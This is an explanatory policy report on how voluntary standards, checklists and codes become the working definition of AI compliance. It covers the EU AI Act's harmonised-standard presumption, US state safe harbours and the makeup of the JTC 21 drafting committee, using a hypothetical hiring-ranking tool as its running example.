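# When Industry-Written Checklists Define Compliance: Standards, Toolkits and Top-Ten Lists for AI

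## What standards, checklists, audits and certificates are

Laws on AI mostly state duties in broad terms. Private bodies then write lists of specific items, and companies work through these lists to show that they have met those duties. In this report, a checklist is any finite list of items against which someone judges a product or an organisation, such as the clauses of a formal standard, a software vendor's compliance toolkit or a top-ten list of security flaws. When regulators, courts, auditors and buyers in practice accept one such list as sufficient proof that a company has complied with the law, the list has become the working definition of compliance.

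Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The tool compares their CVs with a job description or past hiring data and gives the recruiter a "top 5". The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes almost the same product in *Employment*, a page of guidance on the EU's AI Act. Recruiters can override the ranking, but it is the main input to their decision, and it could push down or exclude candidates of a certain gender or with disabilities. The Commission therefore treats the tool as a high-risk system, meaning an AI system whose use makes it subject to the Act's strictest product rules.

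*Article 15* of the Act, as the European Commission publishes it, requires the tool to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. The seller must declare the tool's accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use, but the article gives buyers no threshold for judging whether the declared accuracy is good enough. It is also not obvious what the tool should be accurate about. A ranker that reproduces a firm's past hiring decisions nine times out of ten is very accurate in one sense, but if those decisions were biased, the ranker is biased too.

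The Act's rule on risk has the same gap. The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires that whatever risk remains after the safeguards "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who judges, so the seller will set the threshold if nobody else does. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) suggested that the Commission could decide that a consistent 20 per cent gap in scores between groups such as men and women should trigger further investigation of a job-evaluation system. They also found that European standard-setters were reluctant to fix thresholds of this kind for fundamental rights, because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority to interpret legislation.

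### How the AI Act treats a hiring tool

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems come next, then systems subject only to transparency duties, then everything else, which the Act does not regulate. A system is high-risk if it forms part of a product that EU safety law already covers, or if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas that run from biometrics to the courts. Recruitment is in the fourth area.

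The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a ranking tool stays on that list even with a human reviewer, because classification depends on the tool's intended purpose. Tools that do only narrow or preparatory work, such as scheduling interviews, are exempt unless they profile people. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, can still sell a high-risk system, but must first meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system, a documented way of running its own development and monitoring.

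The provider of a hiring tool checks all this itself. The European Commission's text of *Article 43*, as worded before the July 2026 amendments, prescribes "internal control" for every Annex III area except biometrics. Internal control does not involve a notified body, the EU's term for an outside organisation with official authority to assess products. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to verify that its quality management system meets the Act and to examine its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system does too.

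These rules do not yet bind sellers of hiring tools. They apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. EU legislators postponed the date partly because the standards were late. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list that delay among the reasons compliance had been more burdensome than expected. The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation.

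### Standards and the bodies that write them

A standard is a document in which a committee sets out requirements or guidance for repeated use. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to. Any standard that states requirements is a checklist in the broad sense above, but many checklists do not come from standards committees.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised body drafts at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Companies do not have to follow it, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, those that do get a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume they meet the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Some laws instead contain a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability or penalties if it follows a named framework.

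CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's recognised standards organisations, draft the harmonised standards for the AI Act in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. ISO and IEC are their worldwide counterparts, with national standards bodies as members, and their joint standards carry the prefix ISO/IEC. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government agency that publishes a voluntary risk management framework for AI. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose contributors compile top-ten lists of security risks in software, including one for applications built on language models.

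### Audits, certificates and accreditation

These words have fixed meanings, though people use them loosely in sales material. The usual reference is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary for the testing and certification trade. An audit is a process of obtaining relevant information about a thing and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils "specified requirements". A specified requirement is any need or expectation that someone has stated, in detail or in general terms. The auditor must have the requirements before starting, so an audit of the ranking tool against a list with no item on bias will produce no finding on bias, however careful the auditor is.

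If the result is favourable, somebody issues a statement that the requirements have been fulfilled. What the trade calls that statement depends on who makes it:

- The seller's own statement is a declaration. This remains a first-party check even if the seller brings in a consultant to do the work, so long as the consultant acts on the seller's behalf and under its control.
- A bank that is thinking of buying the tool and sends its own staff to look it over is making a second-party check. The glossary has no special word for the resulting statement.
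- Certification is a statement by a third party, a body that is independent of the seller and has no interest in using the product.

An accreditation body attests that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. It does not evaluate the ranking tool itself.

A certificate applies only within its scope, so one for a company's management system does not cover the products the company makes. The certifier repeats its checks to keep the certificate's statement of conformity valid, and can suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC add that such a statement does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

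### Conforming, complying and being safe

The seller of the ranking tool might tell a customer that it conforms, that it complies, or that it is safe. Customers could easily take these three claims to mean the same thing. Conforming means fulfilling the items on some list, while complying means meeting one's legal duties. The glossary leaves out compliance, as its drafters note. Safety concerns what the tool does to people when someone uses it, which for hiring software has little to do with physical injury. A safety property is a fact about how a system behaves in use that bears on harm. For the ranking tool, the relevant one would be something like how often it ranks a well-qualified disabled applicant below weaker rivals.

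A company can conform to a standard without complying with the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard for AI, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how its product behaves. A seller can meet every clause and hold a genuine certificate. But according to the European Commission, the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new European standard. A company can also comply with the Act without conforming to a harmonised standard, because these standards are voluntary. In biometrics, for example, the Act allows a provider that has not applied the harmonised standard to bring its system to market after a notified body has assessed it.

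Suppose a list requires the seller to record the tool's accuracy separately for men and for women. The seller honestly records 90 per cent for men and 70 per cent for women. The item is now complete, even though the tool works badly for women. If a certifier approved the tool on the strength of such items, the approval would be a false pass, a favourable verdict on an unsafe system. The opposite happens in small firms with good engineers and little paperwork. Their tool may be equally accurate for men and women and still fail the item because nobody recorded the figures.

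A tool can comply with the Act without being safe. This is clearest now, because the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027, and until then a company can sell a badly skewed ranking tool without breaching them (discrimination law is a separate question). Some risk will be lawful even after that date, because Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information, and it allows some risk to remain. Conversely, a provider that left an excellent tool's accuracy figures out of the instructions for use would breach Article 15, even though no applicant would be worse off.

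### Four kinds of list item

How likely a conforming product is to be safe depends a good deal on the items on the list. Nearly all of them fall into four kinds. The examples below, including the 5 per cent figure, are invented.

| What the item calls for | Example for the ranking tool | How a poor tool can still meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | A file states the tool's accuracy, error rates and limits | The figures in the file are bad |
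| Someone carried out an activity | The team held a review of risks to disabled applicants | The review found a risk and the team changed little |
| Someone ran a test | The team tried the tool on incomplete and badly scanned CVs and filed a report | The tool did badly and the report records it |
| The product reached a measured result | On a stated set of test CVs, scores for equally qualified men and women differ by less than 5 per cent | The test CVs leave out the people whom the tool ranks badly |

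The first three are process requirements, which a company meets by doing or documenting something. The fourth is an outcome requirement, which a company meets only if its product reaches a stated, measurable result. An outcome requirement can use the wrong measure or set a lax threshold, but a product can fail it by behaving badly, which is not true of the other three.

*Article 15*, a breakdown of the accuracy article by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, splits the actions that would demonstrate compliance into yes/no items and items that need judgement in context. The yes/no items include documented accuracy and error rates, completed reports of robustness tests, evidence of security tests, and an alert system that warns people when performance drops. Although the alert system is a feature of the product, its presence is enough to meet the item, whether or not it ever catches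 anything. The judgement items include whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use, whether the robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios, and whether the security protections are strong. An office assistant could check most of the yes/no items in an afternoon, but an applicant rejected by the system would care about the judgement items.

Other fields have written outcome requirements. Pouget and Zuhdi point to the Commission's specifications for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. These set out the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, the metrics to record, and the thresholds a test must exceed to be accepted. The AI Act comes close to this in Article 9, which requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. But the article does not set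 the thresholds, so providers choose their own unless a standard sets them.

Measurable items alone do not solve this. The engineering association IEEE has a standard with five tiers of transparency for autonomous systems, which an assessor can check objectively. But Pouget and Zuhdi note that the tiers are not linked to a risk assessment, so they give a company little help in deciding which tier its product needs. In early 2024, before any of the AI Act's harmonised standards existed, many AI standards kept to governance and human control, and Pouget and Zuhdi give a technical reason for this. Engineers can break conventional software into parts and verify each one, but they have to test most machine-learning systems as a whole and hope that the tests resemble later use.

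### Three meanings of "industry-written"

Critics of these lists often call them industry-written, and the phrase covers at least three arrangements.

In the simplest case, a software vendor writes a compliance toolkit, or a trade association writes a code, and publishes it under its own name. Outsiders have no vote on the text.

Elsewhere, a standards committee may be open to academics and consumer groups and decide by consensus, while most of its participants work for companies that will have to follow the standard. Pouget and Zuhdi call the bodies behind the AI Act's standards "industry-led". The European Commission describes JTC 21, the committee drafting them, as a mix of experts from industry, society and academia. Outsiders would struggle to check the balance. In a case before the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission replied that the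 committee shares its list of participants and its minutes among the participants.

In the third arrangement, a public agency or a mixed committee starts from a text that companies have written, amends it, and issues it under its own name. This is harder to spot, because industry may have supplied only the first draft. Standards bodies have a regular procedure for taking in outside texts. Under agreements between CEN and ISO, a European standard can refer to an international one or adopt it in full. Whether the result counts as industry-written depends on who drafted the international text and how much the European committee changed, and readers can't tell either from the name on the cover.

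## How a voluntary list acquires legal force

No law obliges a company to follow a harmonised standard, NIST's framework or an OWASP top ten, but a regulator, court or customer can still end up using any of them to decide whether to accept a product. A list becomes the working definition of compliance when two conditions hold. First, meeting the list must be enough in practice, so that whoever judges the company asks for nothing more. Second, departing from the list must take more work or money than following it, usually because the company must then build its own case or pay an outsider to check its work.

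A voluntary list can acquire force in several ways, some of which give it only partial force. When customers insist on a list that courts ignore, companies pay to follow it but still carry the legal risk. A list is only a convenience if an authority accepts a company's own evidence of compliance just as readily.

### The presumption in the AI Act

The most direct route runs through the EU AI Act's *Article 40*. For the seller of the ranking tool it works like this:

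1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards. Its request covers ten areas, according to the European Commission, from risk management to conformity assessment.
2. The committee drafts a standard and hands it over.
3. The Commission checks the text against the Act and against its own request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clause answers which legal requirement.
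4. The seller builds and documents the tool in line with the standard, or with parts of it.
5. Authorities must then presume that the tool meets the matching requirements.

The European Commission describes the last step as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to "disprove conformity". An official who suspects that the ranking tool is inaccurate cannot simply wait for the seller to prove that it is accurate. This relies heavily on the list, especially when the seller has checked its own tool against it.

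The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirements. If the standard on accuracy deals with overall error rates and no cited standard deals with gaps between groups of applicants, the seller gets no presumption on bias and has to show compliance without it. The annex should show such gaps, but it can list a legal requirement beside a clause that requires very little. The Commission judges whether such a clause "covers" the requirement when it reviews the standard, and a court might later disagree.

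For high-risk systems, Article 40 applies the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter, which cover the system itself. The duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17, outside that section, yet the only standard published by October 2026 is about quality management. A paragraph that legislators added in 2026 mentions a presumption for Sections 2 and 3 together, so they may have assumed that the presumption covers more than the original sentence provides.

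A provider may ignore the standards and use its own methods, but Annex IV of the Act, which sets out the contents of the technical file, then requires it to describe those methods in detail. A provider that followed the standards only has to list them. The seller of hiring software assesses its own product either way, so the main disadvantages of ignoring the standards are the extra writing and the loss of the presumption.

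Makers of some physical products face greater consequences for not applying standards. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments to Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements in Section 2. Article 40 therefore passes both parts of the test, though the second part applies much more strongly to AI in regulated products than to a hiring tool.

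The European Parliament or a member state can also formally object to a standard after it is cited, and the European Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference, as it explained to the Ombudsman.

### What happens when the standards are late

The Commission has a fallback. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 41* it may write "common specifications" itself, and a provider that follows them gets the same kind of presumption. It must first have requested a harmonised standard, and one of these things must have gone wrong:

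- no standards body accepted the request;
- the standards missed the deadline;
- they deal insufficiently with fundamental rights;
- they do not comply with the request.

A further condition is that the Official Journal contains no reference to a standard covering the requirements, and that the Commission doesn't expect one within a reasonable period. If the Commission later cites a suitable standard, it has to repeal the public specifications that overlap with this privately written text.

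Common specifications are voluntary as well, but a provider that departs from them must "duly justify" that its own solution meets the requirements to at least an equivalent level, so even companies that reject a specification are measured against it. Article 40 has no such requirement for harmonised standards, although an official who has a standard available will probably make the comparison anyway.

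The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament. That satisfies the condition on deadlines. It is harder to argue that no standard was expected within a reasonable period, because the committee was still working.

Legislators moved the law's dates instead. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. It gave hiring tools until December 2027 and AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. In the regulation's recitals, the numbered explanations at its start, the European Union cited both the late standards and delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the Act. The committee's lateness therefore helped delay a public law, by 16 months in the case of hiring tools, though it was not the only cause.

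The Commission had proposed to tie the new deadlines to the readiness of the supporting tools, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. Under that plan, slow drafting could have delayed the duties again. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will take effect in December 2027 whether or not an accuracy standard exists. If none does, providers will have to rely on their own documentation, and authorities will have no agreed list to check it against.

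Some high-risk systems will stay exempt for longer. According to the European Union's recitals, a provider that lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the cut-off date may keep selling units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design does not change significantly.

The amendment also extended the use of lists, so a weak item in one list could satisfy two laws. The Commission must now request standards that serve both the AI Act and the older product laws. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the declaration made under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them.

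### Private texts as part of EU law

Private bodies write harmonised standards and their use is voluntary, so their legal status is not obvious. The main ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). Irish Asphalt had supplied a builder with crushed rock under a contract that required the rock to meet the Irish version of a European standard. The RENFORCE Blog (2017), a legal blog at Utrecht University, recounts that the rock did not meet the standard and the building suffered massive damage. The builder sued for the cost of repairs, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court for guidance.

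The judges held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law", and that they could therefore interpret it. A private body had written the text, but the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work, and the standard had no legal effect until the Commission published the reference. The judges reached this conclusion even though manufacturers could prove compliance in other ways.

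The Court of Justice of the European Union also explained that if a construction product meets the standard, member states may not add their own requirements before it can be sold and used. In an earlier case, the court had found that Germany broke EU law by doing so. A harmonised standard can therefore set the maximum that a national authority may require as well as the minimum, which makes it hard for the authority to add anything the committee left out.

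The second half of *James Elliott* limits this legal force. The presumption existed to let products circulate freely. It could settle the matter for a market inspector, but it did not oblige the Irish court, which was hearing a customer's claim, to presume that the rock was of good quality or fit for its purpose. The standard prescribed a method for measuring sulphur, but the court could accept evidence from other tests, including later ones.

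By the same reasoning, an employer that bought a fully conforming ranking tool could still sue if the tool did not work. This reasoning may not fully apply to the AI Act, because the Court of Justice of the European Union relied on the fact that the old construction directive aimed only to remove barriers to trade, while the AI Act also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Still, Article 40 grants a presumption about the Act's own requirements and does not mention sales contracts or discrimination law.

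In 2024 the court annulled the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, copies of several harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission had cited the standards bodies' copyright. The court held that people have an overriding interest in being able to read texts that form part of EU law. It did not decide whether copyright protects standards, and it did not order the standards bodies to stop selling them.

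These rulings leave responsibility for the content of standards awkwardly divided. The European Commission accepts that it must monitor the drafting closely and check the final text, and told the Ombudsman that it has tightened both since *James Elliott*. But it maintains that standardisation is a private activity and that it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and fits the law. A numerical limit on inaccuracy, if a committee ever sets one, would count as technical content.

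### Safe harbours in US states

American states have mostly used safe harbours, which leave the underlying legal duty in place.

Ohio's 2018 data-security law is an early and fairly pure example. After a data breach, customers may sue a company for failing to take reasonable precautions. The law gives the company a defence if it had a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The statute names several, including NIST's cybersecurity framework, the security controls of the non-profit Center for Internet Security, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards. The payment-card industry's standard counts only in combination with another listed framework.

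Ohio's law passes the first part of the test, because a company can defeat the claim by meeting the list. It does less well on the second part, because the customer still has to prove carelessness even when the company has no recognised programme and loses the defence. A company using the defence also has to prove that it conformed, which is the reverse of the burden under Article 40.

Texas's AI law, *H.B. No. 149*, also names a framework, but the protection is narrower than the phrase "NIST safe harbour" suggests. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback from others, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. Only a defendant that relies on internal review must also substantially comply with a framework, which can be NIST's profile for generative AI (a companion to its AI risk framework) or "another nationally or internationally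 recognized" one.

NIST's profile is useful evidence in Texas, but the rest of the state's law makes it even less risky for a company not to follow it. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and must first give notice and wait 60 days. If the company fixes the problem in that time and documents the fix, the attorney general cannot sue. Courts also presume, subject to rebuttal, that the company used reasonable care, whether or not it followed any framework. Penalties for a violation that the company cannot cure run from $80,000 to $200,000, a substantial sum for a small vendor but very little for a large one.

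These provisions might never apply to the ranking tool. Under the Texas law, a gap in outcomes between groups is not enough by itself to show intent to discriminate. A company could sell a skewed tool, follow no framework, and still have a good chance of avoiding liability under this statute.

Colorado went furthest in giving voluntary standards legal force, but its 2024 AI Act never took effect. The Act would have required companies to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of high-risk systems. A company that had found and fixed a violation would have had a defence if it otherwise followed NIST's AI risk management framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable text. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the Act's start date of 30 June, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

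The new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. It drops the impact assessments and risk-management programmes, as a comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A company that had bought an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to prepare for the Colorado defence lost that use for it within a day, because the certificate's legal force under the safe harbour depended on the statute.

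### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. The largest of them must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they take account of national standards, international standards and industry practice. The attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework.

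The statute sets the topics and the developer supplies most of the content, so each company has its own definition of compliance. Departing from the framework has more serious consequences for a developer than rewriting it, since the developer may change the text if it publishes the change and its reasons.

This gives developers an incentive to make vague promises. The attorney general can enforce a promise to halt a release when a model exceeds a stated score on a test, but has little to enforce in a promise to review the results carefully. Having developers publish their own promises weakens this incentive somewhat, because rivals, journalists and researchers can see who has promised what. It also suits a field in which nobody yet knows the right thresholds and a fixed list would soon be out of date. But a developer that keeps a weak promise still fully complies with the duty to follow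 its framework.

### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU took a different approach to general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models as of October 2026. The Commission points developers to the code instead.

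The code gives no presumption of conformity. The European Union's 2026 regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and it removed the Commission's power to approve them through a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and companies may rely on an adequate code to show that they comply. A company that uses neither a code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance.

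On paper this is weaker than Article 40, but the difference may be small in practice. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models and has endorsed the code, so companies have one enforcer to satisfy and know which document it favours. Even without a legal presumption, the code passes both parts of the test fairly well. It differs from harmonised standards mainly in who wrote it.

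Even so, the code's broad commitments are already turning into checklists. Measure 8.1 requires developers of models with systemic risk to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the measure's wording, context and purpose, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and converts the measure into a detailed checklist. This should help companies that honestly want to know what to do, but it also makes it easier for others to fill in four names and do nothing more.

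### Contracts, tenders and insurance

A contract can make a list compulsory even if no lawmaker has mentioned it. In *James Elliott*, Irish Asphalt had to meet the standard because its contract required it. Card companies also use contracts to bind shops to security rules that the card industry wrote. The buyer of a ranking tool can likewise demand an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which the vendor must then get to make the sale.

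Public buyers have more influence because they buy so much. If a city council requires the certificate in a tender, a bidder without one cannot win, however good its product. Insurers could have a similar effect by charging uncertified vendors higher premiums, which would make departing from the list expensive even for vendors whose customers don't care about certification.

EU law has long recognised that voluntary texts can become compulsory in practice. A directive that the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes in *James Elliott* defined technical regulations to include specifications whose observance is compulsory "de jure or de facto". Its examples included voluntary agreements with a public authority and specifications that governments encourage through fiscal or financial measures. Governments had to send drafts of such rules to the Commission for scrutiny. But the directive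 excluded specifications in public tenders from its category of voluntary agreements, and it did not cover private contracts between companies because it applied to governments.

Contracts easily meet the second part of the test, because a seller who departs from the list loses the sale. Whether they meet the first part is less certain. A certificate satisfies the customer who asked for it, but a regulator or an injured applicant never agreed to accept it.

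### When judges treat a policy as proof

Courts can also give a list legal force by treating adherence to it as evidence of good behaviour. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman called the general process legal endogeneity, in which organisations shape the meaning of the laws that regulate them. It begins with a vague duty, such as the duty not to discriminate. Employers respond with visible measures like written policies, grievance procedures and training, often on the advice of lawyers and personnel managers. Once these measures are standard among respectable employers, judges begin to infer from their presence that an employer has treated people fairly.

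In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues studied federal employment-discrimination opinions from the decades after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They coded whether each judge mentioned an employer's compliance measure, treated it as relevant to the outcome, and deferred to it, meaning the judge accepted its presence as a sign of compliance without examining whether it worked. All three became more common over time. Deference was more likely when the person suing had little power, and when the legal theory depended on things inside the organisation that the judge could not observe directly.

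The US Supreme Court made part of this pattern official in two 1998 rulings on sexual harassment by supervisors. If the harassment did not lead to a dismissal, demotion or similar action, an employer may defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the remedies on offer. A written policy with a complaints procedure is the obvious way to start proving reasonable care, though it is not an automatic defence.

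Judges may be right to defer, however. A grievance procedure can catch a biased manager before anyone goes to court, and a personnel department knows more about running one than a judge does. The measures may also have improved over the years, which would justify giving them more credit. Published opinions are also an unusual sample, because most disputes settle or never reach a judge. The 2011 study can show that judges deferred without looking closely, but not how many of those employers had discriminated, because the researchers read opinions and did not investigate workplaces.

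These objections count more against the claim that deference produces wrong verdicts than against the claim that judges defer. If a judge never asks whether a procedure works, a good employer and a bad one with the same handbook will look alike. AI hiring disputes share the features associated with deference in the study, since a rejected applicant usually has far less power than an employer and nobody can see bias in a ranking model by looking at it in court. It is still an inference that judges will treat an AI certificate as they treated grievance procedures, and *James Elliott* shows that a court can keep the two questions apart, because the Irish judges could still ask what was in the rock.

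## Who drafts the European standards for the AI Act

The joint committee JTC 21 is writing the standards that authorities will probably use to judge the ranking tool. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), whose secretariat is the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Far fewer people write the text. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an officer on one national AI committee. The officer said that about twenty people there follow the work, and "people who actually write the standards, it is maximum five".

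### From request to citation

A harmonised standard normally passes through six stages.

| Stage | Who can change the text | What taking part costs |
|---|---|---|
| Commission request | The Commission, which first consults four EU-funded interest groups | Little, but few people have a say |
| Drafting in a working group | Experts who join through a national standards body and work by consensus | Usually a membership fee, plus travel and a lot of time |
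| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country can propose changes, and the committee decides what to do with them | Time to find and read a technical draft before the national deadline |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies accept or reject the finished text | A place on a national committee, usually with the same fee |
| Commission assessment | The Commission can't rewrite the text, but it can refuse to cite it until the committee revises it | Closed to the public |
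| Citation in the Official Journal | Nobody, though the European Parliament or a member state can object | Closed to the public |

The Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, before the Act became law, and amended it in 2025 to match the final rules on high-risk systems. It asked CEN and CENELEC but not ETSI, the third recognised European standards body. Corporate Europe Observatory says ETSI was reportedly left out because US and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

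To get into a working group, a company or charity normally pays its national standards body a membership fee and asks to join the delegation. Experts usually cover their own travel and hotels. One participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents. A multinational can join in every country where it has a branch, so several of its employees can represent different countries in the same working group. Another participant remembered people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager".

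The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be missing from standard-setting. The European Commission puts the average annual grants at €1.37 million for ANEC (consumers), €833,000 for ECOS (the environment), €366,000 for ETUC (workers) and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards (smaller companies). The grants cover all their work on standards, not only AI. The four can argue in the working groups but can't vote on the standards. Some still have a fair amount of influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every group, but ECOS seems mostly to observe.

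Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, who neither vote nor draft. But the drafters have good reason to listen to them, because a draft that the Commission dislikes will not get cited. A trade union with the same complaints would have to persuade the working group. In February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. Later that year the Commission listed improvements that the cybersecurity draft needed, and the drafting team began rewriting the whole draft, as ETUC reported.

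Only the national bodies vote. Each settles its position in a national committee, and the head of its delegation must stick to that position. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three delegations, including Ireland's. Although these employees cannot change the national position in the meeting, they may have had a good deal of influence on it beforehand.

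The Commission then assesses the finished text. For earlier standards it used the consultancy Ernst & Young, which works for several technology companies and has people on JTC 21. For the AI standards, it is relying on staff in its AI Office, with help from its Joint Research Centre.

### The October 2025 decision

By autumn 2025 the committee had missed both of its deadlines. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the whole programme of standards, first stopped it from taking on projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In mid-October they agreed a second set of measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes:

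- A small drafting group, made up of experts who were already active, would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments.
- If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote.
- In that case the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

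The boards wanted the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary and said the boards had consulted the four funded organisations.

ETUC reported in November 2025 that some members of the working groups had "expressed concerns" and that the committee's chair had drawn up an implementation plan in response. ETUC did not say what the concerns were.

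The makeup of the drafting group may be a concern, because the experts who are already active tend to be those whose employers can pay for their time. But the rule on comments looks more serious. Suppose a disability charity points out during the enquiry that the draft standard on bias requires no test with disabled applicants. Normally the committee would consider that comment before the final vote. Under the October rule, if the national bodies approve the draft, the standard is published without the test. The Commission may then cite it, and sellers of ranking tools who follow it will be presumed to comply with the Act while the charity waits for the next version. The charity would do better to persuade national bodies to vote no.

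The Commission has also moved its own check earlier. Its officials confirmed in Copenhagen that they would assess each requested standard before the public enquiry. This lets the drafters fix any problems the officials find, but the officials will do much of their work before the public has commented. They could still refuse to cite a standard that drew a damning comment, but that would cause another delay.

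The boards had good reasons to hurry. Because the standards were late, companies were preparing for a law without knowing how to show that they met it, and rejected applicants had no standard to use either. The ordinary procedure is also very slow. In December 2025 the group on risk management was still finishing its review of more than 400 requests to reconsider its text.

### Counting the participants

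Nobody has published a full list of JTC 21's members and their employers, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for mentions of the committee, then added people named in others' posts or in conference profiles, and found 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, 13 came from civil society, and the remaining 29 fell outside these groups. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Most of those firms had one person each, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

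The European Commission has given two different accounts of who drafts the standards. In January 2025, its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* accepted that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The second account relies on a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. The Commission did not say how many people answered, and the results are on an internal platform.

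The committee may have changed during that year, but both sides could also be right about the same people, depending on who counts as independent. Adding the 29 unclassified people in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample to the academics and civil society groups gives 65 out of 143, or 45 per cent. Including seven of the 24 consultants as well brings the total above half. A self-employed consultant might honestly tick "independent" on a form even if a technology company is paying for the work. Consultants on the committee do not have to declare publicly whom they represent.

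The LinkedIn search has other weaknesses, some of which Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges. It could not confirm everyone's membership, and the Commission says that the committee has more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people found were members, companies and consultancies could have from 39 to 68 per cent of the places, depending on who the other 57 are. The search also probably overstates the share of business somewhat, because consultants use LinkedIn to find clients and civil servants have much less to gain from it. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, sees no reason to think that some kinds of member are more likely than others to mention the committee online.

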